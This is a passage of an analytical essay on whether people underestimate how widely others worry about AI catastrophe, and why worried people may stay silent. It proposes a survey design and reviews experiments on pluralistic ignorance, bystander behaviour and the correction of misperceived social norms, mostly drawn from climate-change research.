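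Other considerations suggest a larger gap. For a decade, 80,000 Hours feared that AI catastrophe would sound like a film plot, which climate change seldom does. People who expect ridicule may not mention their worry, so others underestimate how common it is. AI is also technical, and someone who doesn't understand how it works may assume that few ordinary people have an opinion about whether it could end humanity. AI researchers sometimes reinforce the idea that worry comes from ignorance. In Karanam's table, 5.4% named the public's misunderstanding of AI as their greatest worry and 5.1% named hype, both more than the 3.4% who named existential risk.

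Worry about extinction is also hard to see. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns focused on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. Most Americans have probably seen more signs of worry about jobs or data centres than about human survival.

Finally, people may underestimate concern because their impression of public opinion is out of date. The share of liberals worried about AI ending humanity has risen 19 points since YouGov's 2023 poll, while the share of conservatives has barely changed.

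Americans therefore probably underestimate how many people are at least somewhat concerned (73%), mainly because that share is so large. It is much harder to predict whether the average guess is below 50%, as it was for climate change. It is also uncertain whether Americans overestimate or underestimate how many people believe extinction is likely.

### A survey that would settle it

A decisive survey would need a randomly recruited national sample and at least two wordings, one that most people agree with and one that only a minority does. Researchers could randomly assign half the sample to Quinnipiac's question about concern and the other half to a question about whether extinction because of AI is likely. Each respondent would then answer these items:

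1. Her own answer to the assigned question.
2. A guess about the same question, such as: "Out of 100 American adults, how many would say they are very or somewhat concerned?" Half the respondents would instead guess how many would say they are not.
3. A judgement of whether more Americans would give the first kind of answer or the second.
4. How sure she is of her guess.
5. Guesses about other things whose true shares researchers already know, including car ownership and concern about nuclear war.

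Asking people to guess how many others are unconcerned about AI, and to estimate things unrelated to AI, would help separate a false belief about how many people worry about AI from ordinary estimation error. Concern about nuclear war is a particularly useful comparison because people also fear that nuclear war could end humanity, but it doesn't sound like science fiction.

A survey of 4,000 people would put 1,000 in each of the four combinations of wording and direction. If guesses have a standard deviation of 25 points, the survey would estimate each national perception gap to within about 2.5 points. For a subgroup of 300 people in one combination, the margin would be about 6 points, so the survey could detect a gap as large as the one for climate but not a small one.

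Paying people for accurate guesses would encourage them to think about their answers rather than express a political attitude. The Australian researchers planned bonuses for the few students whose guesses came closest. A small bonus for everyone within five points of the survey's own result would be simpler and wouldn't reward strategic guessing to beat others. People could also look up a poll to earn the bonus, so researchers should limit the time for answering and ask whether respondents remember seeing any poll results. Offering the bonus to only a random half of the sample would show whether it makes a difference.

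Respondents might also misreport their own worry. The Australian trial includes a list experiment, which can detect this. People in one group see four unrelated statements and say only how many they agree with. A second group does the same with those four plus a statement about fearing AI catastrophe. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.7, about 70% agree with the added statement, but no individual has revealed their answer to it. The method is imprecise, so it would need a large sample of its own.

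Researchers should report the guesses of worried and unworried people separately, since a national average can't show whether worried people feel alone. They should also separate the results for liberals and conservatives, and ask each group to estimate opinion in both camps and in the whole country. To study estimates about friends and colleagues, researchers need to survey everyone in a workplace or university department, since a national sample doesn't include a respondent's friends.

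AI researchers and congressional staff would need separate samples. The NLP survey is a model for surveying researchers, although asking for exact percentages would be better than offering five broad ranges. For staff, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes have tested whether senior congressional aides know the preferences of their members' constituents. The same approach could compare aides' guesses about worry over AI with polls of those constituents.

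## How a misjudged majority can stay silent

The dinner guest who thinks only two of the other nine share her worry about AI could keep quiet for several reasons. The others' calm may persuade her there is little to fear. She may expect to look foolish if she speaks. Or she may see no point in raising a problem she thinks nobody else will help solve. These are separate mechanisms, and nearly all the evidence for them comes from research on topics other than AI.

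### The smoke-filled room

In an experiment published in 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke came into the room through a wall vent. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, 75% of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only 10% of those who sat with two actors who glanced at it and went back to their questionnaires did. In another version, all three people in the room were real participants, and someone reported the smoke in three of the eight groups.

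Groups of three reported the smoke in 38% of cases, far less often than if their members had ignored one another. If each had independently had a lone student's 75% chance of reporting it, at least one would have done so in 1 − 0.25³, or 98%, of groups. With only eight groups, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 76%, but even 76% is well below 98%.

Students who had not reported the smoke told the researchers they had decided it wasn't a fire. Most took it for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. Latané and Darley concluded that people are less likely to see something as dangerous when those around them look relaxed. If everyone hides their uncertainty, each person mistakes the others' hesitation for confidence.

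People may also fail to act because they leave the job to others. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, participants overheard someone having a seizure in another room. Only 31% of those who believed four other people were also listening tried to help before the seizure ended, far fewer than among those who thought they were alone. Participants couldn't see how the others reacted, so other people's calm can't be the whole explanation.

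A later study of videos of public conflicts found bystanders much less passive. According to the podcast Skeptoid, at least one bystander intervened in about 90% of the conflicts, and intervention was most likely where the most people were present. But a fight is much harder to mistake for something harmless than smoke is, and a larger crowd contains more people who might step in. The danger from AI is ambiguous, so it is more like the smoke than a fight.

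Still, this mechanism only partly fits worry about AI. People who had been fully reassured by others' calm would tell a pollster that they weren't worried, whereas 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were. The calm of others might explain why almost half of that 73% were only "somewhat" concerned, but it doesn't explain why people who are already worried say nothing.

### Yudkowsky's argument about fire alarms

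Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to campaign about AI risk, thinks embarrassment is the missing factor. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he interprets the smoke experiment as pluralistic ignorance among people who don't want to look panicky. Each tries to appear calm while checking how the others react.

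Yudkowsky's main evidence is how people respond to fire alarms. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, and he can't recall ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a fire. Yet people who would sit through smoke will leave when an alarm rings. If they had stayed because they doubted there was a fire, the alarm should be less likely than the smoke to make them leave. He concludes that the alarm works by creating common knowledge, so nobody loses face by walking out.

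Yudkowsky then argues that there will be no such alarm for AGI, because people will be able to dispute every sign that it is close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. If even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it, outsiders are unlikely to agree on a warning. Anyone who waits until it is socially safe to worry may therefore be too late to help.

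He also describes a conference panel where most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. Yudkowsky infers that their public confidence was not based on a worked-out forecast. If he is right, an audience that took their agreement as a sign of firm private belief would have misjudged them.

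Yudkowsky suggests a thought experiment for readers who feel too uncertain to act. A reader who believes there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years imagines that everyone else believes this too and agrees on what to do about it. If acting then feels much easier, the reader's hesitation was not about when AGI will arrive.

The essay discusses whether people will recognise that AGI is near, but Yudkowsky did not measure what people thought others believed. One of his predictions also now looks wrong. He expected prestigious heads of AI research groups to keep writing articles against fears of AGI until the very end, but by September 2026 leaders of AI companies were issuing warnings themselves.

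### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of machine learning researchers, replied four years later in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She tentatively accepts that people take fewer precautions when others are watching, but disputes both that fire alarms cure this and that people are stuck until something like an alarm comes along.

People often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant sitting with actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. When a Woolworths shop in Manchester burned in 1979, ten people died, all of them in the restaurant, and some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals before leaving. If everyone knows that people sometimes ignore alarms, an alarm can't make anyone certain that the others will take it seriously. Grace thinks alarms mostly help in other ways, by waking people up, making an unbearable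 noise, having the authority of a school or fire brigade behind them, and giving a cautious person a reason to cite besides her own fear. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* offered a simpler explanation, that people have practised leaving since childhood.

Grace also argues that societies have responded to many dangers without an alarm. Concern about ozone damage and early genetic engineering began with a few people and spread as they investigated and argued. She compares this to a household in which one person casually asks whether anyone can smell something, another sniffs and agrees, and a third gets up to look. On this view, embarrassment slows the response to a danger without stopping it.

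She is also unsure that fear of looking afraid is the real obstacle. It can be just as hard to wear a cape in public, correct a professor's equation or leave a room because money seems to be falling from the sky outside. She calls people held back by an audience in this way "groupstruck". One possible reason is that a person who leaves alone is in effect asking the others to follow, which is humiliating if they don't. One test would be to say "I'm just unreasonably cautious" on the way out. That should make leaving easier if the problem is presuming to lead, but harder if it is looking afraid.

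The smoke experiment also doesn't show that groups misjudge danger. There was no fire, so the students who stayed in their seats were right. Perhaps people are too easily alarmed when alone, and being with others corrects this.

Much of Grace's evidence about alarms is anecdotal, including tweets and an experiment that its organisers never wrote up. But her gradual picture suits public opinion on AI better than Yudkowsky's single alarm does, because worried people can learn about one another a few at a time. Her proposals follow from it:

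- People who are worried should say so, because the change from nobody speaking to one person speaking probably helps the most.
- Listeners should meet other people's fears with curiosity instead of laughter.
- Organisers of a discussion should let people talk in pairs before they speak to the whole room.
- Researchers should publish evidence that a worried person can cite, such as her own survey, in which the median machine learning expert gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.
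- Institutions should agree on danger signs and responses in advance, while caution embarrasses nobody, and give someone the authority to halt a project.

Grace adds that once a fear becomes associated with one political side, people on that side feel embarrassed not to express it. If worry about AI keeps growing among liberals but not among conservatives, the same estimate of national opinion might silence a conservative without affecting a liberal.

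### Fear of looking incompetent

Geiger and Swim (2016), in *Climate of silence*, tested whether misjudging others' views makes people less willing to talk about climate change. They drew on the "spiral of silence", a theory by the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann. In this theory, people who think their view is unpopular keep it to themselves, which makes the view seem rarer and silences others who hold it. Geiger and Swim also examined whether people expect that speaking up will make others dislike them or respect them less.

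Their first study involved 305 students at Pennsylvania State University who did not doubt climate change. Early in the term, the students chose the graph they thought best matched other students' opinions. About six weeks later, they imagined working on a project in the library with four classmates and the conversation turning to the weather. They rated how likely they would be to discuss climate change, from −2 (very unlikely) to 2 (very likely).

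| What the student thought about other students | Average willingness to discuss climate change |
|---|---|
| Most are concerned | −0.23 |
| Most are disengaged | −0.40 |
| Opinion is polarised | −0.44 |
| Most doubt climate change | −0.85 |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows, 0.62 points or a little over half a standard deviation, was statistically significant. But students' beliefs about their peers' concern explained only about 3% of the variation in willingness, and even those who believed that most others were concerned leaned towards silence.

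Geiger and Swim treat "most are concerned" as the correct answer, but that is true only if "cautious" students count as concerned. When the researchers screened students for the study, 38% called themselves concerned or very concerned, and another 27% chose "cautious". Politico's poll about AI likewise shows a majority only if "moderate" counts as worry.

Students who thought that most others doubted climate change also expected to seem less competent if they raised it, but not significantly less warm or likeable. Geiger and Swim conclude that fear of losing respect keeps people quiet, but they estimate that expected competence accounts for only 0.09 of the 0.62-point difference, about a seventh, so most of the difference must have some other cause.

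The students' beliefs about the American public had no detectable relationship with their willingness to speak. So someone worried about AI may believe that most Americans agree with her and still keep quiet because she expects the people around her not to take her worry seriously.

In the second study, 194 students took part in classroom sessions with 10 to 23 others. They used electronic clickers to enter their opinions and then saw a fake graph of the class's answers. Geiger and Swim had prepared two graphs and randomly chose which one each session saw. One showed that most of the class was concerned about climate change, and the other that most was not. The students then heard that they were about to discuss the subject in small groups, and rated how willing they were to take part.

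Concerned students were more willing to talk if they had seen the graph of a concerned class, and doubtful students were less willing. The effect was modest, explaining about 4% of the variation that other factors in the analysis did not explain (partial eta squared of 0.04). The researchers also told students in some sessions that concern was rising and students in others that it was falling, but this made no detectable difference.

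The graphs were randomly assigned, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than the library study. But every student saw one of the two graphs, so we can't tell from the results whether the concerned class encouraged worried students or the unconcerned class discouraged them. Everyone in a session also saw the same graph, which makes the evidence weaker than the sample of 194 students suggests. Students rated their willingness to talk, which may differ from how much they then said.

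Fear of seeming incompetent could easily apply to AI, which is at least as technical as climate change. In a poll by Quinnipiac University (2025), only 12% of Americans felt they knew a great deal about AI, and 35% a good amount. Someone who can't explain how a language model works may hesitate to tell a group of people that AI could lead to human extinction, particularly if she expects them to disagree.

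### Waiting for others to act

Raising the subject at dinner is awkward for a moment, but giving up a job or paying for a campaign is a much larger sacrifice and may achieve nothing unless many others do the same. Someone considering such a sacrifice may know that most people share her worry and still wait, because she needs to know how many would act. This would be conditional cooperation, which was consistent with the survey of 125 countries but not established by it. Learning how many would act may also discourage people, since participants in the German and American climate research greatly overestimated how many others would donate.

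Lütz and Wardil (2024), in *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance*, built a mathematical model of groups in which everybody starts by doing nothing. They have in mind a class after a difficult lecture, where each student is confused, sees no raised hands and concludes that silence is the norm. In the model, people take turns. Each one either follows her own inclination or copies the group, and someone who copies will act with probability

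(n/G)^(1−γ),

where G is the size of the group, n is the number of people who have already acted, and γ measures how much influence the first few have. If one person in a group of 20 has acted, a copier follows with a probability of 22% when γ is 0.5 and 74% when it is 0.9. If nobody has acted, the probability is zero, so someone has to go first out of conviction.

When Lütz and Wardil simulated a population of 484, a high rate of copying led to permanent silence. People in the model gradually adopt the attitude they display, so eventually nobody wanted to act. With less copying and influential first movers, many people did act, but they had to overcome the silence again at every new meeting. The model supports Grace's emphasis on the first person to speak. However, its results follow from its assumptions, and its simulated people never estimate how many others agree with them.

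### One hundred people, seventy of them worried

In a simple example, 70 of 100 people are worried about AI catastrophe. Each worried person speaks up if she thinks the share of worried people is at least her personal threshold. The thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so some people would speak even if they thought they were alone, and others only if they thought everyone agreed.

If everyone estimates that 40% are worried, the estimate reaches the thresholds of 40% of the 70 worried people, so 28 speak. Suppose listeners assume that only the people who speak are worried, and lower their estimate to 28%. In the next round about 20 people (0.28 × 70) speak, and in the round after that about 14. The number of speakers shrinks by 30% each round and falls towards zero, although 70 people are still worried.

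Now suppose someone announces the true figure, 70%, and everyone believes it. This time 0.70 × 70, or 49, people speak. But if listeners go back to judging opinion by who speaks, the number of speakers falls in the same way.

| Round | Everyone starts from an estimate of 40% | Everyone hears the true 70% | Everyone hears the true 70% and allows for silent worriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 speakers | 49 speakers | 49 speakers |
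| 2 | 20 | 34 | 49 |
| 3 | 14 | 24 | 49 |
| 4 | 10 | 17 | 49 |

By the third round after the announcement, fewer people speak than the 28 who spoke when everyone believed the figure was 40%. This doesn't happen in the last column because listeners there interpret silence correctly. When 49 people speak, 21 of the 51 silent people are worried. Listeners who assume that about 41% of silent people are worried will keep estimating 70%, so 49 people will keep speaking.

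A smaller allowance for silence helps less. If listeners assume that a fifth of silent people are worried, the number of speakers settles at about 32, whether listeners first estimated 40% or 70%. The announcement then has no lasting effect, and the long-run result depends on how people interpret silence. S. J. Geiger, who led the climate study in 11 countries and is not the Geiger of *Climate of silence*, describes the same feedback in the Association for Psychological Science's *Pro-Climate Sentiments Are More Common Than You Think*. Silence makes it seem that others don't care, and this impression keeps people silent.

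The decline depends on the even spread of thresholds, which is only a convenient assumption. Suppose instead that every worried person would speak once she believed half the group was worried. At an estimate of 40%, nobody would speak. After the announcement, all 70 would speak and thereby confirm the figure, so one announcement would end the silence permanently. If the thresholds were instead spread evenly from 0 to 50%, an estimate of 40% would produce 56 speakers, and all 70 would speak in the next round without any announcement.

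Geiger and Swim suspected that people become gradually less willing to speak as they think fewer others agree, but they did not rule out a tipping point. Researchers could estimate such thresholds for AI by asking people who worry about catastrophe how many of their colleagues would have to agree with them before they raised the subject.

### Other reasons for saying nothing

Polls have measured worry about AI catastrophe far more thoroughly than how often people talk about it, so it is unclear how many worried people stay silent. Geiger and Swim cite a 2015 report in which only a quarter of Americans said they regularly discussed climate change. They point out that someone who doesn't talk about a subject may be holding back or may not be interested.

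Low salience is the most serious rival explanation. The Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten mentioned chatbots, and about one in ten mentioned robots and science fiction, including films like *The Terminator*. Only 3–4% gave a negative view of AI. In YouGov's open-ended interviews, which were not a representative survey, 63% of respondents mentioned help with everyday activities, the most common topic. In Jain's poll, 6% of voters said AI was one of their top two issues. Together, these results suggest that many worried people seldom think about catastrophe unless someone asks.

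Salience can also change without anyone learning what others think. Trippenbach and colleagues credit documentaries such as *An Inconvenient Truth*, about climate change, and *Blackfish*, about captive killer whales, with making their subjects more prominent and mobilising the public. If a film about AI got people discussing extinction the next day without changing their estimates of how many others worry, low salience would better explain their earlier silence.

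People may also be sick of the subject. Talker Research (2026), a commercial pollster, found that 54% of 2,000 American adults were getting tired of hearing about AI. But someone can be tired of chatbot advertisements, for example, and still want a serious conversation about risk. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours that 36% of the public think AI is being made a smaller deal than it should be, and that another 36% think it is described about right.

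Lack of knowledge overlaps with the fear of looking incompetent, but only the fear should depend on the audience. A person who has nothing to say about AI would be as quiet among people who agree with her as among sceptics. In Geiger and Swim's classroom study, the graph changed how competent students expected to seem without teaching them anything about the climate. So, at least for climate change, the audience people expect matters as well as what they know.

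Not knowing what to do may matter more for AI than it did in the smoke-filled room, where anyone could walk out and tell the experimenter. Grace raises a similar problem about the bombing of Hiroshima, which alerted the whole world to nuclear weapons but didn't show people what the equivalent of leaving the building would be. A worried person with no remedy to suggest may expect that bringing up AI at dinner would only spoil the evening, even if she knows that everyone at the table agrees with her.

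A worried person may also keep quiet out of politeness, though probably not to avoid an argument between Democrats and Republicans. The University of Wisconsin–Madison concluded from its national survey that AI is not a polarised issue, although YouGov found that liberals have become more worried than conservatives about human extinction. Geiger and Swim found no clear sign that students kept quiet for fear of being disliked, but those students were imagining a single conversation or preparing to talk to classmates they didn't expect to deal with again. That fear may matter more among friends and colleagues, whom a worried person will see again.

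## Whether correcting the misjudgment changes speech and action

No researchers appear to have published a trial in which they told people how many others worry about AI catastrophe and then checked whether those people said more about it. The evidence comes from experiments that corrected misjudgments about other subjects, mainly climate change. Learning the true figure usually changed what people believed about others, but less often changed their own opinions and donations. Few researchers measured whether anyone spoke up.

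A correction could get the silent dinner guest talking in three ways, which Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues (2026) call liberation, efficacy and corroboration in *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*. Under liberation, she is as worried as before but no longer expects to look foolish. Under efficacy, she decides that speaking is worthwhile because she expects enough others to join in. Under corroboration, she takes other people's worry as evidence about AI and becomes more worried herself, so the correction has persuaded her rather than freed her to say what she already thought.

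### Revised estimates

People revise their estimates when they see a poll result. In *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies*, Galdikiene, Jaraite and Kajackaite (2026) asked 1,587 American Democrats and Republicans what percentage of voters supported a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The average guess was about 62%. Half the participants were then shown the true figure, 66%, next to their own guess. All participants then estimated support among 100 people from a separate survey. Among participants who had first guessed too low, those who saw the true figure gave estimates 9 points higher than those who didn't. Among participants who had guessed too high, seeing it lowered the estimates by 10 points.

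People who are told the true figure can also still guess well below it. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* reports a follow-up with 219 Brazilians, some of whom had just read that 88% of Brazilians believe human activity is at least partly responsible for climate change. Participants who held this belief themselves and had read the figure guessed, on average, that 73% of Brazilians shared it, compared with 64% among believers who had not seen the figure. The message therefore closed only about two fifths of the gap to the true figure. The Americans could win a small prize for accuracy, which may have made them pay more attention, and some Brazilians may have doubted the survey.

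Barnfield and colleagues tested how long the change lasts. In September 2021 they surveyed 2,801 Germans and showed half of them poll results, including that 73% favoured a tax on aviation fuel and 84% thought the government was doing too little for the climate. About two weeks later, 2,019 of them answered again. Those who had seen the results gave estimates 2 to 3 points higher on four of five climate questions. The effect was larger among the third of people whose initial estimates were lowest, and reached 8 points for a carbon tax.

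Some of those Germans may have become less accurate. The 73% came from a poll asking whether the tax was a good idea, but only 60% of the participants who had not seen the page agreed that such a tax should be imposed. Someone who had correctly guessed 60% could have raised her guess to 73% after seeing the page. A campaigner could easily cause the same error about AI by announcing that 73% of Americans expect it to end humanity, when they had said only that they were concerned.

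### Changed opinions

Andre, Boneva and colleagues surveyed 6,000 American adults in April 2021 for *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (2024). They told a third of participants that 62% of Americans say they try to fight global warming, and another third that 79% think Americans should try. The rest saw neither figure. People surveyed the month before had guessed 51% and 61% on average, respectively, so both figures were higher than most participants expected.

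Support for climate policies rose by 0.09 standard deviations after the first message and 0.07 after the second. These effects are small, since a rise of 0.09 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the sample past only about 4 in every 100 people. Nearly all of the change came from people who were sceptical about climate change. It therefore looks more like sceptics treating other people's views as evidence, or wanting to fit in, than like people who were already concerned starting to speak up.

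Other corrections did not change opinions. The page of poll results did not affect Germans' support for climate policies or their plans to fly less and switch to green electricity. It made them slightly more likely to expect parliament to pass some climate laws, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, but this effect was gone by the second survey. In the American carbon tax experiment, the correction had no detectable effect on policy support. In the 11-country study, with 3,653 participants, learning the national figure did not make people who believed in human-caused climate change more willing to change their lifestyles or more likely to call it a higher priority for government.

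One earlier result fits an efficacy explanation better. Barnfield and colleagues describe an experiment by Mildenberger and Tingley in which Americans became more supportive of a climate agreement with China after learning that 98% of Chinese people believed global warming was happening. An agreement achieves little if the other side ignores it, so knowing what the other side believes helps people judge whether signing is worthwhile.

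Researchers have a longer record of trying to correct Americans' beliefs about the opposing political party. Democrats and Republicans each greatly overestimate how much the other side supports political violence. *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence* (Mernyk, Pink and colleagues, 2022) found that a brief correction reduced people's own support for violence by 34% and, in another experiment, their willingness to take part in it by 44%. About a month later, people who had read the correction still supported violence less.

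Later studies were less encouraging. Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, found that correcting people's beliefs about the other party had no effect when they also met competing information, such as a challenge to the figures. Dias, Westwood and colleagues analysed 12 studies together and found only weak effects, according to *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds* (2024). They also ran three experiments, in which participants changed their beliefs about the other party but kept their own attitudes, even when the researchers gave them false figures that made the other party look worse.

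Dias and colleagues also found a possible reason. They surveyed 9,810 partisans between 2022 and 2023, and the same person's estimate of the other party's support for violence or undemocratic practices often changed by 16 to 23 points from one survey to the next. Hostility towards the other party was much steadier, so the estimates probably have little influence on it. Researchers could test whether the same is true for AI by asking the same people to guess twice, a month apart, before trying to correct anyone.

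These studies reassured people about their opponents, whereas in the AI case a worried person would learn that she has more allies than she thought. A study by You and Lee is closer to the AI case because it corrected beliefs about people's own side. According to *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective*, partisans overestimated how hostile their own party was to the other, and correcting this reduced hostility and support for violence.

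### Private action

Andre and colleagues also asked each participant to divide $450 between themselves and a charity that fights global warming. Learning how many Americans try to fight global warming raised the average donation by $12 (about 5%), and learning how many think they should try raised it by $16 (about 6%). People who learned neither figure gave $249 on average. Almost all of the increase came from people who had guessed too low, as one would expect if the correction caused it.

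The participants made this choice straight after reading the message, and the researchers did not contact them again to see whether the effect lasted. The researchers also carried out the decisions of only 25 people chosen at random, so a participant who chose to give away another $16 was very unlikely to lose it. In the surveys by Tiede and his colleagues, where people could give away their own income, neither message had an obvious effect on donations.

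The results were weaker for worried people, the group that matters most for AI. Learning that 62% of Americans try to fight global warming raised donations by $24 among people who were not worried about it, but had no statistically significant effect among people who were. Worried people had room to give more, since about three quarters of those who took climate change seriously could have added at least $25. The message about what Americans think people should do affected the two groups more evenly.

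In the carbon tax experiment, participants divided $10 between themselves and a group that lobbies for climate policies. Those who saw the true level of support gave $1.97 on average, and the others gave $2.19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants who had underestimated support gave about the same whether or not they saw the figure, even though those who saw it raised their estimates by 9 points. Participants who had guessed correctly or too high gave about 60 cents less if they saw it.

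Galdikiene and colleagues call this a boomerang effect and suggest two causes. People may follow a downward correction more readily than an upward one because giving less saves them money. They may also dislike paying more than their share when fewer others support the cause than they had thought. An earlier American experiment by Bolsen and colleagues had similarly uneven results. Barnfield and colleagues report that falsely telling people that few Americans would take climate-friendly steps made participants less willing to take them, while telling them that most would often had no effect.

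The largest test, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024), compared 11 ways of encouraging climate action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was to tell participants what share of people in their own country considered climate change a global emergency. Participants could then do a tedious number-checking task that paid for real trees. None of the 11 approaches increased the number of trees, and several reduced it.

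### Acts that other people can see

None of this rules out an effect on speech. Anonymous donors have no embarrassment to overcome, so learning that others agree with them can't remove any. Madalina Vlasceanu told Milligan that visible behaviour, such as protesting, might do more to encourage climate action among peers than private behaviour, such as donating.

The best-known success comes from Saudi Arabia, where custom gave husbands the final word on whether their wives worked. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott brought together about 500 young married men in Riyadh, in groups of around 30 from the same part of the city. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most of the men underestimated how many in their group agreed. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true share. Each man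 then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service.

About 32% of the men who learned the true share signed their wives up, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, about 16% of the wives of informed men had applied for a job outside the home, against 6% of the other wives. About 6% had been to an interview, against 1% of the other wives. None of the climate corrections discussed here changed behaviour as much or for as long.

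Several features of that experiment helped the correction change behaviour. Support was nearly unanimous, the men learned about people much like themselves, and a wife's job would be visible to relatives and neighbours whose disapproval mattered. The men could also act at once because the decision was already theirs, whereas a person who learns that most Americans worry about AI has no comparable decision to make.

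In *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) came closer to testing whether correcting the misjudgment frees people to speak. Shortly before the 2016 presidential election, they asked Americans in strongly Republican states to authorise a small donation to an anti-immigrant organisation. Of those who believed their choice was anonymous, 54% agreed, compared with 34% of those told that a researcher might contact them about their answers. The 20-point difference roughly measures how many people were hiding a view they expected others to condemn.

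Among participants who first learned that Donald Trump was certain to win their state, the gap between anonymous and identifiable choices almost disappeared. They were no more likely than other participants to agree to the donation anonymously, so the information seems to have changed what they would admit to but not their private opinions. However, participants learned about a candidate's popularity and had to infer from it how common the view was. Agreeing to a donation that one researcher might ask about is also much easier than starting a conversation.

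Three climate experiments measured willingness to talk, and the two that used real poll figures found little effect. In the 11-country study, participants rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to express their opinion on climate change among fellow citizens they didn't know. Learning the true national figure raised willingness by 0.05 standard deviations among people who believed in human-caused climate change. The plausible range was −0.02 to 0.11, so the true effect may be zero.

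The classroom study by Geiger and Swim found a much larger effect, equivalent to about 0.4 standard deviations. It compared two invented graphs with each other, while the 11-country study compared real poll figures with no figures at all. The students also learned about the people they were about to talk to. Either difference could explain the stronger response, and the second suggests that a figure about colleagues might have a larger effect than a national one.

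Galdikiene and colleagues asked participants for the smallest payment they would accept to discuss climate policy for five minutes on video with a stranger from their own party. The average was $13.15 among people who had seen the true support for a carbon tax and $14.20 among those who had not. This difference could well be due to chance. It became significant at the 5% level only after the researchers adjusted for several other variables, including how much each person had donated. Because seeing the true support may also have affected how much people later donated, adjusting for donations can distort the comparison.

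The details are also hard to reconcile with the idea that seeing the figure freed people to speak. Republicans who saw it asked for about $4 less, while Democrats asked for slightly more. Republicans responded similarly whether they supported or opposed the tax, so some opponents may have wanted to argue against it. People who had underestimated support, and so learned that they had more company than they thought, did not respond detectably differently from people who had overestimated it. The researchers also invited two participants to an actual conversation, and both accepted but did not turn up.

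### When more support means less effort

A correction can fix people's beliefs and still reduce action. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied university students in Hong Kong before a pro-democracy march in July 2016. The students said whether they planned to march and guessed how many of the others did. The day before the march, the researchers told some of them the true number. Among those told, students who had underestimated the number became less likely to march, and those who had overestimated it became more likely to.

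In Hong Kong, people did less after learning that participation would be higher than they had thought. This is free-riding, in which people leave a shared task to others once enough others seem to be doing it. It is the reverse of conditional cooperation. It also differs from the boomerang effect in the carbon tax experiment, where people gave less after learning that support was lower than they had thought.

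Andre and colleagues mention the Hong Kong study as a possible reason why their own messages did not significantly increase willingness to volunteer, protest or contact officials. Activism also takes more effort than supporting a policy, and that alone may explain the result.

### Where a correction should work

A simple calculation shows how the same news can have opposite effects. Suppose a person acts if the following sum is above zero:

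benefit − embarrassment × (1 − p) − cost

Here p is her estimate of the share of people who agree with her. She would suffer the embarrassment if her listener disagreed, and she puts the chance of that at 1 − p. The benefit is what she thinks her own act would add. In the table, embarrassment is 10 units for every act, and a correction raises p from 40% to 70%.

| Act | Benefit before and after | Cost | Sum at 40% | Sum at 70% | Effect of the correction |
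|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the subject at dinner | 6, then 6 | 2 | −2 | 1 | She speaks |
| Leaving a job to work on AI safety | 30, then 30 | 50 | −26 | −23 | None |
| Joining a march | 12, then 6 | 4 | 2 | −1 | She stays at home |

The correction reduces her expected embarrassment by 3 units in each case. That is enough to change her decision at dinner, but it is trivial compared with what she would lose by leaving a job. When she is deciding whether to march, the reduction is outweighed by a fall in the benefit of going, because she now expects a large crowd without her. That benefit could instead rise if she thought the march would fail unless many people came. If she doesn't believe the figure, p stays at 40% and none of these changes occur.

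The experiments roughly follow this pattern:

| Experiment | Act | Could others disapprove? | Effect of learning that more people agree or take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi men | Signing a wife up for a job service | Yes | Up from 23% to 32% |
| Anti-immigrant donation | Agreeing when a researcher might ask about it | Yes | Rose almost to the anonymous level |
| *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* | Willingness to state an opinion to strangers | Perhaps | Up 0.05 standard deviations, possibly zero |
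| Andre and colleagues | Anonymous donation | No | Up 5–6% |
| Galdikiene and colleagues | Anonymous donation by people who had guessed too low | No | None detected |
| Hong Kong students | Joining a march | Yes | Down |

The two largest increases came where people had the most reason to fear disapproval. But the six experiments covered different subjects in different countries, and it is easy to find a pattern in six results after the fact. Fear of disapproval also doesn't explain why donations rose in the experiment by Andre and colleagues, since nobody would have disapproved of donating. Conditional cooperation might explain that increase.

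### Which case talking about AI resembles

Raising AI catastrophe in conversation takes little effort, and other people hear it. A worried person may well fear looking incompetent or odd, as the students in the climate research did. She is also less likely to free-ride than she would be with a march, because strangers who discuss AI elsewhere don't get her own friends and family talking about it. In these respects, talking about AI is more like the anti-immigrant donation and the Saudi job service than like a protest or a gift to charity.

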